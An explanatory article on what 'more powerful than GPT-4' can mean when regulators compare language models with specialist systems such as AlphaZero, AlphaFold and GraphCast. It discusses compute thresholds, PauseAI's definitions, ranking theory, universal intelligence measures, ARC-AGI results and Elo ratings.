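# Comparing AI systems that are not language models with GPT-4: measures of capability and their use as regulatory cutoffs

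## What "more powerful than GPT-4" was meant to say

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for many kinds of computer program, including ones that write text, play chess, forecast the weather, design proteins or steer robots. Anyone who wants to regulate the most advanced of them has to say which ones those are, and since 2023 several proposals have done so by comparison with a single product, GPT-4. The American company OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It is a large language model, a program that learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Comparing it with another language model is fairly easy to begin, since both can take the same written tests. It is much less clear what to compare when the other program produces chess moves or protein sequences.

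### The letter and the objection

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" entered the policy debate with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

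The letter does not define "more powerful", but it gives some clues. FLI described the pause as a step back from a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", which suggests size. Its worry about machines that compete with people "at general tasks" suggests breadth, and both sources it cited for this worry are papers about GPT-4. FLI also quoted with approval OpenAI's remark that the leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth rate of computing power used to create new models.

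Nine days later FLI published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). One question in it is what anyone can expect from six months when "we don't even know what 'more powerful than GPT-4' means". FLI didn't attribute this objection to a particular critic. It answered that most researchers currently agree that a training run's total computation is a good proxy for how powerful the run is, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold".

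Training is the process in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model does well on the examples it is given. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Training compute appeals to regulators as a proxy because a developer can calculate it before a planned run, whereas nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

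FLI put no number on the threshold, and its word "currently" is a hedge. Elsewhere in the FAQ, it called for a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is not the same as more powerful, and did not say whether "larger" refers to parameters or compute. It also said that the call addressed "a very small pool of actors". That remark is probably the best guide to what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant in March 2023. It was shorthand for the next few training runs at OpenAI and its closest competitors, which would produce more language models, so nobody had to work out how a weather model compares with GPT-4.

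FLI was also concerned about systems that a pause on models larger than GPT-4 would not have covered. Its FAQ lists among the dangers a model built to design therapeutic drugs, which researchers showed in 2022 could generate novel biochemical weapons instead.

### GPT-4 as a yardstick

OpenAI described its model in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), one of the two papers FLI cited. GPT-4 takes in text and images and produces text, including computer code, although at release the public could give it only text. OpenAI later sold several revised models under the same name, and newer models have long since overtaken the original, so "GPT-4" has to mean the March 2023 version when it is used as a standard of comparison.

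Much of OpenAI's evidence for GPT-4's ability comes from exams written for people. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, which OpenAI placed at around the top 10% of test takers. It scored 163 on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, or about the 88th percentile. It did badly elsewhere, scoring 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature and receiving a rating in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a programming contest site. OpenAI also reported results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to physics. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of its questions correctly, while random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

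So even on language tasks, GPT-4 has different scores on different tests rather than a single level of capability. It helps to define capability strictly as what a system can do on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. The conditions matter because the same model can do more when given a calculator or a web browser. The model is the trained network, while the system also includes its tools, search procedures and interface, as with ChatGPT, the product through which most people first encountered GPT-4. FLI wrote "systems" in its letter and "models" in its FAQ, but anyone writing a rule would have to choose one.

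OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute, which FLI had proposed as the proxy, along with the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the construction of the dataset and the training method. It cited competition and safety. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how developers train AI models, estimates the training compute at about 2×10^25 FLOP. A chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 600 years to perform that many. A cutoff set at GPT-4's training compute would therefore rest on an outside estimate that OpenAI has never confirmed.

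### Systems that do something else

Much of AI is a long way from GPT-4. A non-language model is one whose main output is something other than human language or code, and a specialist model is one that its developers trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. The two categories overlap heavily, as these examples show:

- AlphaZero (DeepMind, 2017) plays chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi at a superhuman level. It learned each game by playing against itself, and it chooses a move by combining a trained network with a search through possible continuations.
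- AlphaFold (DeepMind) predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. The version that made it famous dates from 2020.
- ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale, 2024) also works on proteins, but it generates new ones. It is a biological model, meaning one trained mainly on biological data.
- GraphCast (Google DeepMind, 2023) takes two recent snapshots of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and forecasts the weather around the globe for up to ten days.
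- Veo 3 (Google, 2025) turns a written description into a short video clip with sound.
- The Tiny Recursive Model (Samsung, 2025) solves grid puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes by revising its own answer again and again. It has about 7 million parameters, which is minute by current standards.
- A robot-control model built on a language model is the borderline case. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) is an early one: its developers took a model that had learned from text and images on the web and trained it further to produce motor commands, coded as strings of numbers. Its main output is movement, but there is a language model inside.

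GPT-4 differs most obviously from nearly everything on this list in its generality, the range of distinct tasks that a system performs competently. Generality is independent of how well the system does any one of them. AlphaFold is far better than GPT-4 at predicting protein structures but has very little generality, while GPT-4 has a lot despite its middling performance on many tasks. The European Union's AI Act, whose definition Aspen Digital reproduces, also uses the concept, reserving the term "general-purpose AI model" for models with "significant generality".

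### PauseAI's definition

The fullest attempt to say what the letter had left open came from PauseAI, a volunteer movement that campaigns for an international treaty to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In a version of its proposal dated 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) counted a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters
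- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP
- its developers or others expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's

Under the treaty, states would allow the training of "general AI systems" in this class only if someone can guarantee their safety. PauseAI added that the rule does not target narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. A separate clause would require an international agency's approval for every training run above a much lower size, for instance a billion parameters. It refers to "AI models" and makes no exception for narrow ones.

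The limits on parameters and compute have the great merit of applying to any model, whatever its output. But if Epoch AI's estimate is right, the compute limit of 10^25 FLOP is only about half of GPT-4's training compute. A model trained with 60% of GPT-4's compute would therefore count as "more powerful than GPT-4", and so would GPT-4 itself if OpenAI trained it again. A campaign that wants to err on the side of caution may be happy with that, but the limit is a round number that only roughly matches GPT-4's compute.

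The drafts suggest that PauseAI added the capability condition later. What looks like an early version of its page on the risks of pausing used a single limit of 10^25 FLOP and admitted that nobody could be certain this was safe, since better data, better training methods or new ways of running a model can greatly improve performance. The published page, *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, has all three conditions and explains that the capability condition is meant to catch smaller models that are still dangerous. It also concedes that a capability cap is "tricky" to enforce, because it is hard to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

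A more basic difficulty is that the definition is circular. "More powerful than GPT-4" means having capabilities that exceed GPT-4's, and PauseAI did not say on which tasks. AlphaZero beats GPT-4 at chess but cannot read a bar exam question. If one superior capability is enough, the condition covers AlphaZero and any decent chess program of the 1990s. If a model has to be better at every task, no specialist model will ever meet the condition, including one that designs toxins. The remark about cancer diagnosis suggests that PauseAI had something like the second reading in mind.

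In an unofficial copy of the proposal dated 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) no longer mentioned GPT-4 in the definition and set the third condition at an expected score above 86% on MMLU, which is very nearly GPT-4's own score. This removes the circularity, since MMLU is a public exam with an answer key, but the condition cannot be applied to most of the systems listed above. GraphCast, for example, cannot take the exam, so it has no score to compare with the threshold. The same version also uses the three conditions to define "general AI models", so any model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP counts as general, even if it does only one thing.

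It is uncertain how firmly PauseAI stood behind the exam score. The PauseAI website describes the proposal with the same headline as the copy, a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", but does not mention an exam score. PauseAI (2026) has since issued a further version, dated April 2026. The wording also moved away from GPT-4 in PauseAI's FAQ. One draft called for a ban on AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", while the same sentence in the *FAQ* on the main site has "more powerful general AI systems".

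### Why PauseAI left "narrow" undefined

PauseAI decided against defining "narrow" AI and exempting whatever fits, though that would be the obvious way to leave narrow systems alone. It gave two reasons at different times. In an apparently older draft of the page on the risks of pausing, PauseAI wrote that there are "strong incentives to stretch the definition of 'narrow' AI". A company will find a way to call its system narrow if its training run would otherwise be illegal.

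On the published page, PauseAI gave a different reason: a sufficiently powerful narrow model might not stay narrow. A very strong image generator might produce pictures of working code, and a very strong video model might produce a film in which an AI plans a successful takeover. Models often get better at a narrow task by learning things that are useful well beyond it. PauseAI gave the example of ChatGPT, which learned a good deal about the world even though its developers trained it "only" to predict the next word. The image and video cases are conjectures, and PauseAI cited no system that had done either. The point about next-word prediction is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4 would have seemed like a narrow model to anyone judging it only by its training task.

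For both reasons, PauseAI sets its limits by size instead of exempting "narrow" models. It expects this to be harmless because "virtually all" narrow models are small enough to fall outside the limits. That claim is about the models built so far, and it holds only as long as nobody trains a specialist model at GPT-4's scale. Of the systems above, Veo 3 is the closest to the kind that PauseAI had in mind.

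### What became of the phrase

Most people who wanted to turn the slogan into a rule chose compute as the measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, records that the participants could not agree on what a "pause" was. It gives models "using more training compute than GPT-4" as an example of what governments might ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have states promise not to develop systems beyond a "Moratorium Threshold" of computing power and to regulate those beyond a "Danger Threshold". Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also state their limits on training in FLOP.

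Some proposals deal with specialist systems through exemptions. *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, allows training runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval, about one two-thousandth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. For larger runs, an executive council can create exceptions by a two-thirds vote for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. This avoids having to define "narrow" in advance but requires a political decision about each field.

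A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar compares AI systems with humans instead of with another AI system. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office, one way for a system to fall under the ban is to match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". AlphaZero would not meet that criterion however well it plays board games, but people could still dispute how many domains make a broad range.

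## Why unlike systems have no single ranking

People can argue about how many domains make a "broad range" because a system is capable only relative to some list of tasks. Ranking systems is easy when the list has one task, but when it has more, a system can lead on one task and trail on another, and then someone has to decide how much each task counts.

### Dominance

The least controversial approach is to count one system as at least as capable as another only if it scores at least as well on every task in the set. This relation is usually called dominance. It requires no judgement about how many exam marks a chess win is worth, because the dominating system isn't behind on any task. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A also dominates C.

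However, dominance leaves many pairs of systems unranked. Mathematicians call such a relation a partial order, whereas a total order ranks every pair. If the tasks include both chess and the bar exam, neither GPT-4 nor AlphaZero dominates the other, because AlphaZero is better at chess and GPT-4 is better at the bar exam. Being incomparable doesn't make them equally capable, since someone who needs a contract explained can't use AlphaZero instead of GPT-4.

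Dominance can still rank similar systems. If a newer language model outscores GPT-4 on every exam in OpenAI's technical report, it dominates GPT-4 on that set, and few people would object to calling it more capable. But each added task could be an exception, so dominance ranks fewer pairs of systems as the set grows.

### What weights do

The usual way to impose a single ranking is to weight each task and compare the systems' weighted averages. The scores below, out of 100, are invented for illustration.

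| System | Written exam | Chess | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 95 | 50 |

None of the three dominates another. Their averages depend on the weights as follows:

| Weights (exam / chess / protein) | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 64 | 60 | 41 | A, B, C |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 40 | 60 | 71 | C, B, A |
| equal | 46.7 | 60 | 55 | B, C, A |

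Every system comes first under one of the weightings, and swapping the weights of chess and the exam reverses the whole order, even though no system's performance has changed. If A had dominated B, no choice of weights could have put A behind B. The order of two systems therefore depends on the weights exactly when neither dominates the other, and the weights don't come from the evidence about the systems.

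Weighting tasks equally is also a choice. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019), which covers image tasks, points out that a plain average implicitly gives more weight to groups with more tasks and to tasks on which scores have more room to vary. If the designer of the invented test split the written exam into ten subjects and kept chess as one task, equal weights would make the exam count ten times as much as chess. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) questions the assumption behind averaging itself, that a high score on one task can compensate for a low score on another.

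### When a system cannot take the test

The example assumed that all three systems could attempt all three tasks, but real systems often can't. GPT-4 can write chess moves, so a low score at chess is a real result. GraphCast, the weather model, cannot take a bar exam question as input, so its score on that exam is undefined. Recording a zero would falsely imply that it took the exam. On a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU, a zero would also imply that GraphCast does worse than random guessing.

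To average the scores, an evaluator has to decide how to treat a test that a system cannot take. Suppose system C cannot take the written exam. If the evaluator counts the exam as zero, C's equal-weight average is 48.3, and it ranks second to B, which averages 60. If the evaluator leaves the exam out and averages C's other two scores, C gets 72.5 and ranks first.

Counting gaps as zeros favours generalists, and a designer can push any specialist towards the bottom by adding more tasks that it cannot attempt. Leaving out the gaps favours specialists. A program that only plays chess and scores 95 would average 95, higher than any system in the table. A third option is to compare systems only on tasks that all of them can attempt. This is fair where such tasks exist, but there may be none for GraphCast and AlphaZero.

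### Tasks as voters

A benchmark designer could also discard the points and keep only the order in which systems finish on each task. This takes care of the unequal scales. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treated such a benchmark as an election in which the tasks vote and the models are the candidates. They adapted a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1950 that no voting rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. For benchmarks, the conditions are:

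- no single task dictates the result
- a model that finishes ahead of another on every task also finishes ahead overall
- the order of two models depends only on how those two compare, not on which other models take part
- the method works for any pattern of results on three or more tasks, with three or more models

Ranking models by their number of wins violates the condition that other models shouldn't affect how two models rank against each other. In Zhang and Hardt's worked example, three models are ranked on nine tasks. The order is 1, 2, 3 on four tasks, 2, 3, 1 on three and 3, 1, 2 on two. Models 1 and 2 tie with ten head-to-head wins each, and model 3 has seven. A fourth model is then added, which loses to model 2 on all nine tasks and to model 1 on six. Model 2 now leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16, although the results between them haven't changed.

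Majority voting between pairs does no better with the original three models. Model 1 beats model 2 on six of the nine tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five, so the results form a cycle instead of a ranking. Some conditions rule out such cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) uses one from Amartya Sen, which in effect limits how the tasks may disagree. Another response is to accept a partial order, though *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that benchmark designers usually aim for a single total order despite Arrow's theorem.

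Arrow's theorem shows that problems are possible but not how serious they are in practice. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured diversity and sensitivity in 18 existing benchmarks, seven that average scores and eleven that count wins. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the ranking, from 0 (the same order every time) to 1 (no agreement beyond chance). Sensitivity is how far the final ranking can move under changes that should not affect it. For the benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which pulls every model's score towards chance without altering the models' order on that task. For the benchmarks that count wins, they added weaker models.

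More diverse benchmarks had less stable rankings. Among benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 or 0.77, depending on how Zhang and Hardt measured movement in the rankings. Among benchmarks that count wins, it was 0.61 or 0.50. SuperGLUE, a set of eight fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the most damaging change moved a model by a third of the leaderboard's length. OpenLLM, whose six tests range from common sense to mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and a model could move by 86% of the leaderboard's length.

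Those figures are worst cases. An algorithm searched for the most harmful change and could scramble nearly all of a task's answers, which is close to deleting the task. When it had to leave at least half of each task intact, the largest move on OpenLLM was still 45%. These benchmarks cover only language, code or images. A benchmark that combined bar exams with chess, protein folding and weather forecasting would presumably be far more diverse, and if the pattern carries over, its ranking would depend even more on irrelevant details.

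Single scores work reasonably well for people because human abilities tend to go together. *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, in Scientific American, reports that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, which many psychologists attribute to a common factor called *g*. But the psychologist Alison Gopnik told the magazine that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly but plan poorly. For AI systems as different as AlphaZero and GPT-4, skill at one task predicts skill at another even less well. Whether a common scale can still be fitted to their test results is partly an empirical question.

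### Including every possible task

Rather than pick tasks, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed to include all of them. In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. Chess is one such environment if the reward comes with winning. The agent's universal intelligence is

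Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

where

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment
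- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit, so that an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much

Since the set of environments is infinite, they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight, and justified this by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is the best. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should continue with 10, even though a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

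The formula ranks specialists and generalists on one scale, and specialists score low. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It gets a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward elsewhere. It therefore ranks below a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a human would score, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

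Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify the weights. The weights are also a problem for regulation, because simple tasks are not necessarily the important ones. Designing a toxin matters a great deal, even if it takes a long program to describe the task.

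The most serious problem is the choice of reference machine. A program that is short on one computer can be long on another, so changing the machine changes the weights. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could alter the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be large. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which a very short program describes a world that gives zero reward forever after any departure from that agent's behaviour. This world gets so much weight that the agent scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. On another specially chosen machine, AIXI, the theoretical agent with the top score on the original machine, scores almost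 nothing. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter also called these machines unnatural, and a less contrived machine might well produce a ranking that most people would accept. But there is no agreed test for which machines are natural. They cite a 2010 attempt, but its method turned out to have no solution. A legislator who adopted the formula would still be choosing weights, but in a form that hardly anyone could read.

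Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another when the set contains every environment that a program can describe. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Whenever two agents would act differently at some point, some environment rewards the weaker one forever for its choice and gives the stronger one nothing, so dominance over this set cannot rank even an excellent agent above a terrible one.

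### Efficiency instead of skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, and treated skill itself as merely the output of that process. His measure accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge its designers built in), its experience (the data and practice it has had), and the difficulty of generalising from these to a new task. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) paraphrases the measure as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required.

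If a measure takes into account how much experience a system needed to learn a skill, AlphaZero's superhuman chess counts for less because it took an enormous number of practice games, and GPT-4's exam results count for less because it was trained on a huge body of text. A person who learns a new card game in ten minutes does well by comparison.

Chollet's definition still requires a choice of tasks, because it measures efficiency "over a scope of tasks". He argued that for general AI, the scope and the built-in knowledge should resemble those of humans. He based the ARC-AGI benchmarks on this definition, using grid puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The Tiny Recursive Model,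 a model built specifically for grid puzzles, lends some support to that objection.

Efficiency is also a strange thing to regulate. Two models that can design the same toxin are equally dangerous, even if one needed a thousand times more data to learn how and is therefore less intelligent by Chollet's definition.

### The "Levels of AGI" grid

*Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, 2023), sorts systems into a grid that separates performance from generality. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The grid's rows compare a system's performance with that of people and, above the lowest level, only with adults who have the relevant skill. The columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which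 do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new ones.

| Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent: at least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2 (images) | none yet |
| 4. Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
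| 5. Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none yet |

The placements reflect the systems of 2023. Morris and colleagues judged chatbots "Competent" at a few tasks, such as writing short essays, but only "Emerging" at most tasks. ChatGPT therefore sits four rows below AlphaFold, which is in the column for narrower systems. The grid has no rule for weighing rows against columns, so the two systems remain incomparable, as they are under dominance.

 

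The grid would need to be more precise to serve as a cutoff. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks that make up the general column, and they declined to say what share of them a system must pass, beyond expecting a very high percentage short of 100. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer graded levels of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that the grid makes generality all or nothing, and they based their five levels on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

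Many non-language models are hard to compare with people. No meteorologist works out a ten-day global forecast by hand, so the useful comparison for GraphCast is with other forecasting programs, and rating it "better than everyone" gives little information about how good it is. The robot-control model is hard to rate for a different reason. Morris and colleagues held that physical skills add to a system's generality, but their general column covers only non-physical tasks, so the model's main output does not count toward a place in that column.

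Later work also measures AI systems against people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares them with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and its successor, GPT-5, at 57%. AlphaFold would have no score in most of these areas. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the grid, proposes a taxonomy of human cognition because existing tests neither cover all of it nor compare systems robustly with people. Covering more human abilities would make comparisons between chatbots more precise, but it would not help much with a system whose one skill is something no human can do.

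### Comparison by imitation

Systems can also be compared without a task list. *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026), a blog post from a laboratory at MIT, generalises the Turing test, in which a machine passes if human judges cannot tell it from a person. To compare system A with system B, a copy of B acts as the judge and talks to a partner that is equally likely to be another copy of B or a copy of A instructed to pass as B. If the judge identifies its partner correctly no more than slightly over half the time, A counts as at least as intelligent as B. The reasoning is that A can then do whatever B can do, as far as B can tell.

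Mitropolsky thinks imitation tests have an advantage over ordinary exams, whose questions and answers end up in the training data of later models. Making an imitation test public would not spoil it and might even improve it, since the models would learn to ask each other harder questions.

AlphaZero cannot take part, because it can neither understand the instructions nor question its partner. Even if the rules allowed chess moves as well as sentences, GPT-4 would play too badly to pass for AlphaZero, and AlphaZero could not write the sentences needed to pass for GPT-4. Under the definition, if each agent can spot the other's imitation, neither counts as at least as intelligent as the other. The definition therefore does not guarantee Mitropolsky's claim that any two agents are comparable.

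Even among chatbots, A could fail the test despite being better at every useful task, because two copies of B might recognise each other by some odd verbal habit. The comparisons also may not form a consistent chain. Mitropolsky proves that they do, but only for a restricted class of agents and a modified test in which the judge can consult a fresh copy of itself. In the post, Mitropolsky announces experiments on current models but gives no results.

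### Four meanings of "more powerful"

Much of the confusion about "more powerful than GPT-4" comes from using one phrase for four different claims.

- "Better at everything" is dominance. A later language model may be more powerful than GPT-4 in this sense, at least on a stated set of exams. AlphaZero, AlphaFold and GraphCast are not, and GPT-4 is not more powerful than they are.
- "Broader" means having more generality, and here GPT-4 is far ahead of every specialist. To turn this into a rule, someone has to decide what counts as a distinct task and what counts as competent.
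- "Better at one thing" is the easiest claim to test and the least useful as a cutoff on its own. AlphaZero is more powerful than GPT-4 at chess, but a pocket calculator is more powerful than GPT-4 at long division.
- "More consequential" means having larger effects on the world, good or bad. The drug-design model that generated biochemical weapons would fail any test of breadth, yet its output could matter more than a thousand competent essays.

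Most people who want a cutoff probably care mainly about consequence, which is the hardest of these to infer from a test score. Breadth does not guarantee consequence, because, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note, a general technology changes society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to further inventions. Morris and colleagues add that risk depends on the interface, the task, the setting and the user, and they grade a system's autonomy separately from its capability. Two copies of the same model can therefore differ in consequence if one drafts emails for a person to check and the other runs laboratory equipment unsupervised.

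## Testing unlike systems on the same tasks

A single experiment can settle only one of the four claims that "more powerful" can stand for, which is that one system is better at one thing. An evaluator gives both systems the same task and compares the results. Both systems must be able to take in the task and give answers that can be scored by the same rule, as GPT-4 and AlphaZero can in chess.

The evaluator also has to set equal rules on practice, tools and running time. An exam compares two students poorly if only one has practiced on old papers or only one may use a calculator. With AI systems, it is often unclear what equal rules would be, and published comparisons rarely have them.

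### Grid puzzles

In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle follows a different rule and that none requires language or specialised knowledge, only ideas that children pick up early, such as objects and simple counting. There is unlikely to be a fairer common test for language models and non-language models. The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

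The Tiny Recursive Model is a network of only two layers. It starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer and a block of numbers that serves as scratch paper. The network revises the scratch paper six times and then the answer once. It goes through this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, compared its scores with those of much larger language models:

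| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | not given | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | not given | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

DeepSeek R1 has nearly 100,000 times as many parameters and solved about a third as many of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. All the language models in the table are "reasoning" models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-4 answered straight away, and newer models that do the same scored far lower. In 2025 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmarks, measured Grok 3 at 5.5% and Llama 4 Maverick at 4.4% on ARC-AGI-1, and both at 0% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-4 is two years older and would presumably have done no better.

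The Tiny Recursive Model's figures come from Jolicoeur-Martineau's own tests on public puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* counts a score as verified only if ARC Prize has run the system itself on "semi-private" puzzles, which it does not publish. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a verified score of 32% for the Tiny Recursive Model's larger predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, compared with a claimed 41% on public puzzles. The table also seems to mix the two kinds of puzzle, since its 1.3% for DeepSeek R1 matches ARC Prize's semi-private result.

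Other tests of the Tiny Recursive Model gave slightly lower scores. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, reran the copy that ARC Prize had published for verification and got 40% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. R. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, reports 6.67% on semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a version that stayed within the ARC Prize competition's compute limits. The model still appears to outperform most language models of early 2025, but by a little less than the table suggests.

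That advantage is weak evidence of general puzzle-solving ability, because Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate Tiny Recursive Model for each kind of puzzle. The best design for Sudoku solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus but none of a set of hard mazes, which needed a different design. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini solved none of the puzzles in either set. But an ordinary Sudoku program with no machine learning would beat all of these models at Sudoku.

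The model also can't answer a new ARC puzzle just by reading it, as a language model does. Chollet and colleagues describe it as one of several methods that do their task-specific training at test time, on the worked examples of the puzzles they have to solve. The network's input includes a code that identifies each puzzle. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the codes with blank or random ones, accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They suspect that the code works like a key that retrieves a small program for that one puzzle, though they did not look inside the network to check.

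Language models have since overtaken it by a wide margin. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed a verified score of 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), ARC Prize reported that the newer model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Still, ranking AI systems by ARC score in October 2025 would have put a 7-million-parameter puzzle solver above Gemini 2.5 Pro.

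### Chess and Elo ratings

Chess has a better-developed measure. The Elo system turns the results of games into a rating for each player. If player A has the rating R(A) and player B has R(B), the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each game, the two ratings move in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score, so a player gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

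The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change nothing. A rating is therefore meaningful only within a pool of players who have played each other or share opponents. People, chess programs and language models mostly play in separate pools.

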